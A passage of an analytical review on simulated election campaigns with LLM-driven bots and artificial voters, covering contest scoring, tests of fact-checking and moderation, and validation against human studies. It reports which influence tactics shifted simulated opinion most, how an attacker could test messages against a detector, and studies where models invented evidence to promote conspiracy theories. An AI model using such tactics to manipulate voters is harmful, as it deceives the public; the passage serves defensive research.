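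Such an exercise produces participants' judgements. The Vancouver surveys covered 14 participants in one session and 13 in the other. Their average rating of the threat from AI rose from 3.9 to 4.0 out of 5, which could be two or three people moving by one point. Two of the other published averages seem to be swapped. Both sessions started at 4.3 on the importance of academic researchers, but the published overall average is 3.6. That number fits the question about removal powers, where the sessions started at 3.8 and 3.4.

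These opinions can help a designer decide what to simulate, but they can't show whether the rumour about the machines would reduce votes or trust more than the deepfakes would. An exercise takes an afternoon, and its participants may well think of responses that a programmer working alone never would.

### Scoring change that lasts

The 2026 contest built on Capture the Narrative was for school students. It followed Win the Farm, a 2025 competition based on *Animal Farm* that UNSW launched with the education programme Day of AI Australia (UNSW, 2025). According to Day of AI Australia's *On the Fence*, each team of students from Years 7 to 10 would deploy up to three AI agents between 2 and 13 November. The animals of Coolabah Creek then had to choose between a new health product and their usual high-quality feed. The organisers were due to announce the winners on 16 November, but no figures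 on how far opinion moved appear to be public. Three agents are much easier to supervise than 40 bots, but under the rules agents still score points "through their activity".

Awarding points for activity, such as clicks, suits a study of people who spread false stories for advertising money and don't care who wins. Shi mentions Fake It To Make It, a game inspired by Macedonian teenagers who did this before the 2016 US election. A study of election campaigns needs to reward votes or opinions instead, so that players pursue the same goal as campaigners.

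Vassar and colleagues suggest that future rounds give more credit for sustained changes of opinion and less for each additional post. This would fix a weakness of scores that count every change. If a citizen's support for Hawthorne goes from 5 to 7, back to 5, up to 7 and back to 5 again, such a score could give credit four times, although support ends up where it started. It would give credit only once for a citizen who moves from 5 to 6 and stays there.

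A contest that measures lasting change must also determine which team caused it. Exposure records like IO Factory's can partly solve this problem. Olejnik and colleagues also keep plans separate from results. Their AI system drafts narratives with a core message, emotional hooks and rough indicators of effectiveness, but they never count those indicators as outcomes. A contest could treat likes the same way, letting players see and learn from them without rewarding players for them.

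A record of exposures can't rule out that the citizen would have changed its mind anyway. The platform can deal with this by hiding each team's posts from a randomly chosen half of the citizens, with a separate draw for every team. The team's score is then:

change among citizens who could see its posts − change among citizens who couldn't

The organisers would take the final measurement a week after all the bots stop. In this made-up example, the team is campaigning for Hawthorne:

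| Average support for Hawthorne (0–10) | Start | Election day | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could see the team's posts | 5.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Could not see them | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

On election day the team's effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points. A week later it is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 points, which is the team's score. The team gets no credit for the general drift towards Hawthorne, or for reaching citizens whose minds it didn't change. For a team on Castillo's side, a fall in support for Hawthorne would count as positive.

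This method needs no reruns, but it can understate a team's effect, because citizens who can't see the team's posts may still hear about them from others. The scores would also be noisy. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 2 points, 4,000 citizens give a margin of error of about ±0.12 for each team, which is small enough to distinguish a score of 0.2 from zero but not from a rival's 0.15. Even 0.2 may be optimistic for 40 bots, given that IO Factory's 1,000 operators shifted opinion by only 0.13 to 0.34 points. Having fewer, larger teams would make the ranking more reliable. If that isn't possible, the organisers should be ready to declare ties.

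A limit on posts would do more against spam than a gradual reduction in credit. The limit should apply to the whole team, since a limit per account would only encourage teams to use all 40 accounts. The allies who shared servers in 2025 might still pool their allowances, so the organisers would have to watch for teams that post the same content.

They can also test the scoring before the contest opens by entering two bots of their own, one that repeats a slogan all day and another that answers undecided citizens individually. If the slogan bot wins, they need to find out whether it changed more minds or exploited a flaw in the scoring.

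## Testing countermeasures in a simulated campaign

Platforms can respond to manipulation by removing posts, adding fact-checks or changing people's feeds, and AI companies can build systems that refuse to mislead. Researchers can test these defences in a simulated campaign before anyone imposes them on real voters. They need to compare runs with and without the defence, both under attack and with no attack, because a defence can change opinions or suppress ordinary speech even when nobody is attacking.

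### Four versions of one election

Suppose a network of bots spreads false stories about Brandt, and the platform puts a warning on every post that its detector considers suspicious. Researchers run the election in four versions, with the same voters and news in each, and get these (made-up) results:

| Version | Change in trust in Brandt (0–10) | Ordinary voters' posts with a warning |
|---|---|---|
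| No campaign, no defence | −0.1 | 0% |
| Campaign alone | −0.9 | 0% |
| Campaign with the defence | −0.5 | 7% |
| Defence alone | −0.3 | 6% |

Without warnings, the campaign lowers trust in Brandt by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points. With warnings, it lowers trust by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 points. The share of the campaign's effect that the warnings remove is:

1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 75%

The warnings make voters warier of Brandt even when there are no bots, and this accounts for half of the 0.4-point difference between the fall of 0.5 and the baseline's 0.1. Without the defence-alone version, a researcher would miss this effect and conclude that half the damage remained. The platform's warnings would have the same effect in every election, including those nobody attacks. Labels on AI-made advertisements carry a similar risk, since they lowered trust even in an advertisement made without AI.

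The calculation subtracts one difference from another, so it needs about twice as many runs of each version to be as precise as a simple comparison of two versions. It is also unreliable when the campaign has little effect. If the campaign's effect were 0.02 points, random variation of the same size could make a useless defence look perfect.

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, ran all four versions on networks built from Twitter and Reddit data. Their manipulators, usually six accounts, post often and take extreme positions on both sides of an issue to polarise users rather than win votes. The researchers measure polarisation as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1.

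One defence uses contrarian moderators, accounts that argue against whatever most of their neighbours believe. In highly polarised networks with manipulators, contrarian moderators generally worked better than neutral ones. Without manipulators, they could increase polarisation by exposing moderate users to extreme views. A test that only used the defence when manipulators were present would have missed this effect.

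The researchers also tried changing the platform, for example by mixing older posts into people's feeds, filtering out some extreme posts or getting quiet users to post more. These defences reduced the manipulators' effect but generally didn't bring polarisation back to its baseline.

Part of that shortfall may come from the measure, because the formula counts every account, including the manipulators. In a town of 100, three manipulators at −1 and three at 1 would produce a variance of 0.06 even if everyone else stayed neutral, and no defence could remove it. The problem shrinks as the network grows. A designer can avoid it by measuring only ordinary users, as Olejnik and colleagues do in IO Factory.

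### Fact-checking in MOSAIC

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of fact-checking on a network of users simulated by LLMs. Each simulation starts with 50 users and adds up to two more at each of 40 steps. The users have personas and memories. They see news posts, about a tenth of which are false, and can like, share, comment on or flag them.

With community notes, users can attach a correction to a post and rate other users' corrections, as on X. With third-party checking, a separate LLM reviews a few posts at each step, and the program removes any that the LLM judges false with at least 90% confidence. The hybrid strategy combines the two and lowers that threshold to 70% for posts with community notes. The table shows the combined number of likes, shares and comments for each model used to simulate the users.

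| Users and posts | No fact-checking | Community notes | Third-party | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, false posts | 149 | 125 | 736 | 395 |
| DeepSeek-V3, true posts | 6,460 | 9,322 | 14,489 | 13,389 |
| GPT-4o, false posts | 12 | 35 | 374 | 249 |
| GPT-4o, true posts | 346 | 1,145 | 6,939 | 7,123 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, false posts | 38 | 0 | 349 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, true posts | 1,120 | 1,495 | 13,508 | 16,288 |

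Reactions to true posts rose under every strategy, but reactions to false posts also rose in six of the nine comparisons. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fact-checking suppresses misinformation. One of their main charts tracks the gap between reactions to true and false posts, which can grow even when both kinds of reactions increase. With GPT-4o and hybrid checking, the gap grew from 334 to 6,874 while reactions to false posts increased twentyfold.

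With community notes, the share of reactions that went to false posts fell for all three models. Third-party checking raised that share from 2.3% to 4.8% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 3.4% to 5.1% with GPT-4o. This increase isn't necessarily harmful, because most of the reactions were comments, which may be rebuttals. MOSAIC records users' actions but not their beliefs, so it can't show whether fact-checking left anyone better informed.

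The fact-checkers also judged some true posts false. In three set-ups with GPT-4o, between 49% and 78% of the posts that the third-party checker judged false were true. With the hybrid strategy, this share fell to 26%. A platform that automatically removed posts judged false could delete an accurate report about Brandt's voting record.

With third-party checking, reactions to true posts rose twelvefold for Claude. Removing misinformation can't explain the rise, because according to the published figures the checker didn't correctly identify a single false post. Liu and colleagues suspect that LLM-simulated users stay quiet when they are unsure whether a post is true, so a prompt that merely implies someone is checking may encourage them to react. The rise could also be chance, since the paper appears to report one run for each combination. A placebo test, in which users receive the same prompt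 but the checker never acts, would help separate these explanations.

The defences in MOSAIC also had little to stop, because even without fact-checking, its GPT-4o users reacted only 12 times to 50 false posts. False news spread no faster than true news, whereas studies of people have found that it spreads faster. Liu and colleagues think the models' safety training may be one reason for the difference.

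They also compared the reactions of 204 people with those of agents built from the same people's survey answers. The people shared posts about twice as often as the agents, while differences in likes and comments were not statistically significant. But this comparison didn't include fact-checking, so it can't show whether people would respond to a community note as the agents did.

Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2025), in *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, studied toxic behaviour instead of false news. Their simulator runs a parallel version of the same conversations that differs only in its moderation, and they found that personalised moderation worked best.

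### Why reach and belief change can disagree

A defence also has to target the part of a campaign that does the damage. In *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks*, Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues (2026) compared three attacks on a network of 1,000 accounts. Hostile accounts released a new narrative, amplified one already popular, or replied to posts supporting a narrative they opposed.

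Buitrago López, Ortega Pastor and colleagues (2025) presented the simulator in *Agent-based simulation of online social networks and disinformation*. An LLM writes the posts, but the simulator uses a table of probabilities to choose whether a user reads, posts, replies or shares next. Each type of user has its own table, so "lurkers", for example, mostly read. This makes behaviour easier to explain than when an LLM chooses every action. The researchers checked that the networks had a realistic structure and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 200 posts. The posts averaged 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness, although another Gemini model had written them.

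In the 2026 experiments, hostile accounts made up 0, 4, 6, 8, 15, 30 or 45% of the network, with five runs at each level. Reach is the share of ordinary users who read at least one hostile message. To measure belief change, the researchers asked these users the same five questions before and during the campaign.

The researchers compared the answers using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A voter who moves from 50/50 on whether a story is true to 90/10 scores about 0.15. A move to 10/90 gives the same score, so the measure shows the size of a change but not its direction. It can also miss a change, because the researchers rescale the five answers before comparing them. If all five scores doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the divergence would be zero. Average agreement with the narrative, which they plot separately,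 is easier to interpret.

| Attack | Reach | Agreement without hostile accounts | Agreement with hostile accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a narrative | Above 80% only when at least 30% of accounts were hostile | Fell | Fell more slowly with few hostile accounts, rose with many |
| Amplifying a popular narrative | Typically above 80% at every level | Rose | Rose slightly more |
| Replying against a popular narrative | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% hostile accounts | Rose | Fell at every level |

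A new narrative starts with no audience, so it needs many accounts to be seen. Amplifiers and repliers attach their messages to discussions that people are already reading, so even a few accounts have high reach. But amplifiers push opinion in the direction it is already moving and add little, while repliers reverse the trend. Reach also counts someone who reads one hostile message the same as someone who reads fifty.

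The ranking is uncertain because each tactic was tested on a different topic. The new narrative was about immigration, the amplified one was about China, Europe and the United States, and the replies were about the war in Ukraine. Replying may be more persuasive, or opinions about the war may have been easier to shift in this simulation. The paper is also inconsistent about reach. Amplification ranks first in the abstract, but replies rank first on both measures in the comparison at the end.

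The study tests no defence, but it shows why a test should measure both reach and opinion change. Suppose a limit on reposting cuts an amplification campaign's reach from 95% to 50%. The limit may protect hardly anyone's opinion, because the campaign was changing few opinions anyway, yet it would look like a success if the test measured only reach. A detector that looks for large numbers of hostile accounts could miss a small group replying in popular threads.

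### Safeguards tested on people

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested safeguards on 3,996 Americans in four experiments. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI system that argued either for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after. These are the average changes in the first three experiments:

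| AI system | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

GPT-4o's own safeguards made little difference. The accuracy rule reduced the increase in belief by about 61%, from 11.9 to 4.6, and left debunking almost as effective. That comparison is between separately recruited groups, whose average ages were 59 and 48, and Costello and colleagues call the third experiment exploratory. But they randomly assigned participants within each experiment, which provides good evidence that the AI was better at debunking conspiracy theories than at promoting them under the accuracy rule.

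The rule weakened the model's arguments and sometimes led it to depart from its instructions. In about 15% of conversations the model failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against it while presenting accurate information. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, so it must have risen by about 7.8 in the others. Weaker arguments therefore account for roughly 4 of the 7 points that the rule removed, and the model's failure to follow instructions accounts for the other 3.

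Even accurate arguments could mislead, because the AI could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. Similarly, the clinic post's two claims about Brandt could both be true and pass a fact-check, yet together suggest a bribe that never happened.

Correction seems to work even better. After the AI had argued for a theory, participants learned that it might have lied, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, average belief dropped from 13.6 points above its starting level to 5.8 points below it.

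The four-version comparison makes that less certain. Debunking also lowers belief among people who have not been misled, by 12.1 points in the same experiment. If the correction alone would have lowered belief by the same amount, the misled participants still ended up 12.1 − 5.8 = 6.3 points more convinced than if they had received only the correction. The correction would then have removed only 54% of the original effect. The true figure may be higher, because the correction dealt with specific false claims and might have lowered belief less by itself. Finding out would require a correction-only group. Everyone in this group also received the correction within minutes, whereas many people who see a smear in an election never see the correction.

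In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 tried to promote the theory in 88 to 97% of conversations and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 tried to promote it in only 21% and usually argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points. Nasim and Fay's vaccine campaigner behaved much like GPT-5.2, which spoiled their comparison of rival campaigns. The same behavior would protect real voters, but only to a limited extent, because a campaign can switch to a more compliant model.

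Participants in this experiment also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share willing to post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, while no model arguing for the theory raised that share by more than 9 points. A simulation in which artificial voters post whatever they believe would therefore overstate how far misinformation spreads.

### Screening defences cheaply

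Simulation can help researchers decide which defences are worth testing on people. Liu and colleagues spent about $940 on LLM access for their experiments. Their survey of 204 people cost $640, so at the same rate, testing one defence on four groups of 400 people would cost about $5,000.

Simulation is most useful for finding faults that don't depend on how voters think. It can show that a fact-checker removes true posts or that a campaign agent doesn't follow an accuracy rule. Researchers should be more cautious about rejecting a defence because artificial voters didn't respond to it. A measure that discourages people from sharing false stories would appear to have almost no effect in MOSAIC, where hardly any agents share them. The debunking agent in Qasmi and colleagues' game could look more effective than it is, because the game's designers gave it a head start.

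### Could a simulator help an attacker rehearse?

A simulator that compares attacks could also help an attacker choose one, a risk Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper. In their earlier paper, they say that their campaigns run in a closed environment and that they did not systematically try to bypass the LLM's safeguards. They also ask users to run experiments only in controlled settings and to focus on defence, analysis and training. Olejnik and colleagues argue that simulation lets defenders study a campaign's patterns before those patterns appear at scale on real platforms.

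Attackers could use these simulations too. Anyone can download MOSAIC's code, and a request for responsible use won't stop an attacker. A better argument for building them is that defenders have more to gain. An attacker can post on a real platform and see what works, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, but a defender can't ethically manipulate voters to test a filter. Builders can't argue that their simulations are too unrealistic to help attackers, because unrealistic simulations would be of little use to defenders too.

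The risk is greater if a simulator includes a platform's real detection system. An attacker could try different messages until one got through, and that message might also get through on the real platform, even if the artificial voters were nothing like people. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing the design and results but restricting access to the detector.

The argument that this research helps defenders is also stronger when researchers test defences. The 2026 comparison ranks three attacks without testing a countermeasure, and Olejnik and colleagues leave moderation, counter-campaigns and inoculation to future work. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues published their code too, but tested seven defences alongside the attack.

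## Checking whether artificial voters react as people do

Most results from simulated campaigns depend on artificial voters responding to messages as people would. Researchers can check that only against data from people, and they can compare four things.

| What to compare | In the election between Adler and Brandt |
|---|---|
| Average opinion | Voters' mean trust in Brandt |
| Spread within a group | How much Brandt's supporters differ from one another |
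| Change after a message | How far trust in Brandt falls after the clinic post |
| Pattern after many interactions | Whether weeks of discussion bring voters together or split them into camps |

A simulation can get one of these right and another badly wrong. Suppose researchers repeat the first experiment with the clinic post on artificial voters. The people's (made-up) results are the same as before:

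| Trust in Brandt (0–10) | Neutral post | Attack post | Everyone | Effect of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 | −1.2 |
| Artificial voters | 5.5 | 5.3 | 5.4 | −0.2 |

Average trust is the same in both populations, and the simulation is off by only 0.5 points in each half, yet it shows only a sixth of the damage. A simulator that has only been shown to match an election result could easily have this fault.

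### Stereotyped voters

The spread of opinion matters because an attack changes votes only among people who were close to switching. Suppose members of Brandt's party trust Brandt 3 points more than Adler on average, and an attack cuts this margin by 1 point for everyone. If the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 9% of the party switches to Adler. If the standard deviation is 1 point, only about 2% does.

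The views of LLM-simulated voters tend to vary less than those of real voters. Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026), in *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, compared political personas played by LLMs with data from people. The personas captured the broad differences between parties, but members of the same party varied too little and showed stereotyped views. The researchers then ran 1,080 structured dialogues between agents with different personalities to test how the persuader's rhetorical strategy affected its success. The agents interacted much as theory predicts, but their beliefs shifted further than people's do. Agreement with theory is a weaker test than agreement with human behavior, because the theory may have been in the LLM's training data.

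Too little variety among artificial voters and too strong a reaction can also offset each other. In the example, voters with half the human spread would still produce a swing of nearly 10% if the attack moved them by 1.7 points instead of 1, so the vote would look about right even though both the spread and the reaction were wrong.

Giving an LLM more background about each voter might reduce stereotyping. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents modelled on 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. Each agent replied to a tweet that the real user had also answered. In one version, the LLM received only a score for the user's political leaning. In the other, it received the user's name, biography and 30 of their tweets.

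With the tweets, DeepSeek's replies for Republican users matched their politics about 95% of the time, up from 45% without them. But for neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%, so the voters campaigns most want to reach nearly disappeared from the simulation. The label "neutral" also covers people who praise each party equally often and may write few neutral posts, so the fairest comparison is with the same users' real replies. Nudo and colleagues conclude that the agents were more partisan than the people they simulated.

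The agents' replies also became more toxic. About 5% of people's replies were toxic, and the share was smaller for agents that knew only a user's leaning. Google's models exceeded the human rate when given the tweets. DeepSeek used the rainbow emoji in its tweets nearly 20 times as often as people did.

More background did bring the agents' vocabulary closer to the users', and with that background the larger Gemini model reproduced the users' politics better than the other models did. But the tweets all came from a collection about the election, so they showed each person at their most political. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a general sample of someone's posts might give different results. A designer with access to such a sample should probably use it.

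### Opinions before and after a message

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) reran part of an earlier human study with 12 open-weight LLMs to test their reactions as well as their starting opinions. In the original study, people read a statement about immigration or about oil and fuel and rated their belief in it from 0 to 4. They then saw other participants' ratings, could revise their own, and chose whom to follow. Each LLM played 341 of these people, using their demographic details and personality scores, and saw the same ratings from others. With three statements per person, this gave 1,023 comparisons for each model.

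The table shows people and four of the models. "Pull towards others" is the correlation between how far the others' average was from a participant's first rating and how far the participant then moved.

| | Average first rating | Standard deviation | Pull towards others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.25 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.21 | 1.22 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.97 | 1.01 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.20 | 1.46 | 0.38 |
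| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | 1.37 | −0.02 |

A researcher who checked only the first ratings would have chosen Llama 3 70B, because its ratings matched people's almost perfectly in average and spread. But Llama conformed much more than people did. Gemma 3 27B conformed about as much as people did, though its starting opinions did not match theirs.

Eleven of the 12 models had a stronger pull than people, eight of them significantly so, and larger models were not reliably better. The best model's first ratings correlated at only 0.31 with those of the individuals it was simulating. Models that reason before answering tended to reject the statements. They may have identified many of them as false, since two thirds were. Knowledge of the facts probably causes baseline drift in simulated campaigns in a similar way.

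The evidence on conformity has two weaknesses. Each LLM revised its own first rating, not the person's, so people and models started from different ratings. The correlation also overstates influence when answers are noisy. A voter who gives an unusually high rating by chance will probably give a lower one next time, which looks like movement towards the others even if the voter ignored them. Asking everyone to rate the statement twice without seeing any other ratings would show how much of the apparent influence is noise.

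In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 British participants to rate three proposals, including a universal basic income, on a five-point scale. The participants read three Reddit comments about each proposal and then rated it again. The researchers gave six LLMs each participant's real opinion as a starting point.

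When given people's real starting opinions, five of the six models showed no significant lean in either direction afterwards. But positive and negative errors can cancel out in an average. GPT-5-Mini's average was the most accurate, 0.01 points from people's, but it was typically off by 0.82 points for individuals, compared with 0.64 for Gemini 3 Flash. Some errors also cancelled out across the three proposals. Every model got the overall distribution of opinions significantly wrong, usually with too many neutral voters and too few extreme ones.

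People also kept their original opinion more often than the models did, but moved further when they changed it. Average trust in Brandt falls by 0.5 points if one voter in ten loses 5 points and the rest lose none. It falls just as much if every voter loses half a point, but then nobody has really turned against Brandt.

Without the real starting opinions, all six models failed. This is a particular problem for simulated campaigns because a designer can supply real opinions only for the first round. After that, each voter starts from an opinion that the LLM produced. The population may then gradually move away from the conditions in which the LLM was accurate, a risk that Pohl and colleagues call "simulation drift".

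### Groups that agree too readily

Errors in single reactions can build up once simulated voters talk to one another. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) collected human discussions that researchers can use to test for this. They put 2,788 Americans into 697 groups of four and gave each group one controversial topic. Participants privately rated their opinion from 1 to 6, then had a four-minute chat with each of the other three members in turn, writing a short public post before each chat. Afterward, they privately rated their opinion again.

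The researchers then had LLMs play the members of the same groups. Each agent received a participant's demographic details, first opinion, reasons and first post, and the agents wrote the rest of the discussion. The table shows the average change in the standard deviation of opinions within a group.

| | Public posts | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | −0.34 |
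| Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on the human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

Private disagreement fell more than three times as much among the ordinary Llama agents as among people. One participant, who started at 1 on the scale, distrusted mainstream news and still called it biased in the last round. The agent playing this person announced "a change of heart" and ended at 6. People also moved towards their partners, but the agents responded too strongly to what their partners said.

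Training on human discussions made the agents behave more like people, even for new groups and new topics, although their private opinions then converged slightly too little. Predictions were also more accurate when the LLM continued a real human conversation than when agents replied to each other. So a researcher who tests artificial voters one answer at a time will probably overestimate how closely a group of them behaves like a group of people.

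A fitted DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of others, exaggerated agreement even more in public posts (−0.37). Replacing the LLM with a simple formula therefore does not guarantee realistic disagreement.

These agents became too moderate in conversation with a partner, whereas those of Nudo and colleagues became too partisan when writing a single reply in the style of someone's political tweets. An artificial electorate that both posts and holds discussions could make both errors, so one general correction for being too extreme or too moderate would not fix both.

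### Following a belief through a conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue against people's initial views and asked them to rate their belief from 0 to 100 after every message it sent. These ratings can show when someone changed their mind, which ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't.

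The analysis sorted 84 people into two groups. One group of 44 hardly moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 moved early, then drifted partway back, ending about 44 points closer. The method would have produced two groups from almost any data, and the researchers concede that the groups mostly reflect how far people moved. Still, a simulation in which everyone shifts steadily by 23 points would match the average but hardly any individual's changes.

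Moore and colleagues compared three simulated targets of persuasion. The first was an ordinary LLM. The second was an LLM whose prompt described how several related beliefs depend on each other. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention spans supports the belief that social media makes people stupid. The third stored those beliefs as probabilities in a Bayesian network outside the LLM. In this third version, an LLM split each incoming message into separate claims, a program adjusted the probabilities, and the LLM wrote a reply consistent with them.

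The researchers tested all three with a crude persuader that only repeated the proposition after the words "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". Repetition moved the ordinary LLM about 8 points further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the LLM by 89 points, while arguments moved it by less than 1. The Bayesian target moved about 7 points less under repetition than under argument.

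This affected which persuader appeared best. Among six persuaders, the crude one came second against the ordinary LLM, first against the LLM that knew the structure, and last against the Bayesian target. A campaign agent that learns by practising on ordinary LLM voters could therefore learn to repeat slogans. Repeating a bare claim probably persuades people less than arguing for it, but the experiment doesn't establish that because the researchers tested repetition only on simulated targets.

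The ordinary LLM was also easier to persuade of one side of an issue than the other. The average gap was about 15 points, compared with 8 for the Bayesian target. In a mock election, a gap like this could give one candidate an advantage unrelated to the campaign.

The Bayesian target's resemblance to people is less certain. An LLM judge gave its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for the other two targets, but this score does not measure belief. When the researchers compared the targets' final beliefs and belief changes with those of people who had started from similar beliefs, the three targets were almost equally accurate, with errors of 0.143 to 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1.

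Using another person's answer as the prediction gave a slightly larger error, 0.151, than using the simulations. This kind of error score favors simulations with too little variety, so their lower error doesn't show that they match people better than other people do. Suppose equal numbers of people end at 2, 5 and 8. Always guessing 5 is wrong by 2 points on average, while guessing the answer of a randomly chosen person is wrong by about 2.7. Researchers therefore need to report the spread as well.

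### The Facebook turnout experiment

The Stanford simulation in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* is probably the most impressive match between artificial voters and a real election. It imitates an experiment on 61 million Facebook users, published in 2012, that compared a plain message encouraging people to vote with a social message that also showed which friends had voted. The social message increased turnout, but the plain one had no measurable effect.

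The simulation has about 20,000 agents, played by three versions of GPT-4.1. Its plain message reads "VOTE OR BE SILENCED! One ballot = one voice. Use yours." The social version adds the number of users likely to vote and the names of up to six of them whom the agent follows. The researchers ran the election five times under each condition.

| | Facebook | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain message | No measurable effect | +1.2 points when everyone received it |
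| Direct effect of the social message | +0.39 points | +3.9 points |
| Indirect effect through other users | About 4.7 times the direct effect | About 0.4 times the direct effect |

The simulation reproduced two important results, that the social message worked better and that it influenced voters through their contacts as well as directly. The simulation used census profiles and a real Twitter network, and nobody programmed the size of either effect. This supports using artificial voters, particularly to decide which of two messages to test on people.

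The direct effect of the message was ten times too large in the simulation. On Facebook, most of the extra votes came through other users, but in the simulation most came from the message itself. A campaign that relied on the simulation would spend too much on reaching people directly and too little on reaching people with many friends.

The researchers point out that their agents saw messages for about a month, while Facebook users saw one on election day, and that other turnout experiments have found effects of 1 to 10%. Both are reasonable explanations for a larger effect. But the agents also read each message immediately before being asked whether they would vote, which may have indicated to the LLM what answer to give. Ranking the two messages correctly is also a fairly easy test, since the social message contains all of the plain one plus extra encouragement.

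The Facebook study's results may also have been in the models' training data. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 June 2024, about 12 years after the study appeared, and the Stanford researchers don't appear to have tested whether their agents could identify it. The tenfold error doesn't rule out recall. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), a study of simulated asset markets, GPT-4.1 and several other models correctly named a published experiment's paper and authors from its instructions. They could describe its main findings at least some of the time, but none could report how large the price bubbles had been. Recall of this kind would produce an effect in the right direction but of the wrong size, as in the turnout simulation.

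### A validation procedure

Before anyone sees the human results, a researcher using artificial voters to study the clinic post should record the model version, the prompts, the predicted effect and the largest error that would still count as a match. Otherwise, they could easily adjust the prompt until the simulation agrees with people, or choose a generous error margin afterwards.

Even a margin chosen in advance can make the test meaningless. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, suggest checking whether a prediction of "no effect" would also pass. With *b* as the effect measured in people, *SE* as its standard error and *δ* as the margin, it passes the usual test of equivalence if:

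|*b*| + 1.645 × *SE* < *δ*

Suppose the clinic post lowers people's trust in Brandt by 0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.1, and the margin is 0.5. Artificial voters who ignored the post completely could still pass, because the left side would be 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.46, which is below the margin.

Shao and colleagues reanalysed GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments. The predicted and real effects correlated at 0.81, and 58 of 156 predictions were within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect. But a prediction of no effect would also have met that standard in 42 of those 58 cases. The other 16 are more useful evidence, because a model that didn't respond to the experiments at all would have produced only one or two such matches. GPT-4's predictions did capture something about how people react, though much less than the 58 matches suggest.

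The human experiment should be unpublished, so that the model can't have been trained on the result. Researchers can run one themselves, or ask colleagues to withhold their results until the predictions are in. If they have to use a published experiment, they should at least test whether the model has memorized the result. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a simple test that gives the model the reference and the claim but no data, asks for the effect size, and flags the study if the answer is within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one. A model that can't reproduce the number may still have learned the direction of the effect, so researchers should also ask it what the study found.

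Researchers should compare artificial voters with people on how much their answers change, as well as on the answers themselves. Artificial voters should start from the participants' real opinions, and both groups should answer the same questions before and after the post. In Shao and colleagues' own test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced people's intentions to speak or act on climate change in three of four comparisons, but a prediction of no effect would have passed all four. Beliefs about what other people think moved by 0.065 standard deviations in the simulation, compared with 0.351 in people. The artificial voters reacted far too little in this case, but those in *Green Bots versus Red Bots* reacted too much, so researchers can't correct the results by shrinking every simulated effect by a fixed amount.

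Two additions would make the test more demanding. Some participants, human and artificial, should see only a bare slogan such as "Brandt is dishonest", which would supply the human comparison that Moore and colleagues lacked. Others should discuss the post in small groups, so that researchers can compare how much disagreement remains among people and among artificial voters. If the simulation matches people for single posts but not for discussions, researchers can still use it to help choose between posts.

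Finally, researchers should report the results for each group of voters, using groups they chose beforehand. In this made-up example, Brandt's and Adler's supporters each make up 40% of the electorate and undecided voters 20%:

| Change in trust in Brandt | People | Artificial voters |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt's supporters | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Adler's supporters | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Undecided voters | −2.4 | −1.0 |
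| Everyone | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The simulation matches the overall change exactly, but it overstates the damage among Brandt's supporters by a factor of four and misses more than half the damage among undecided voters.

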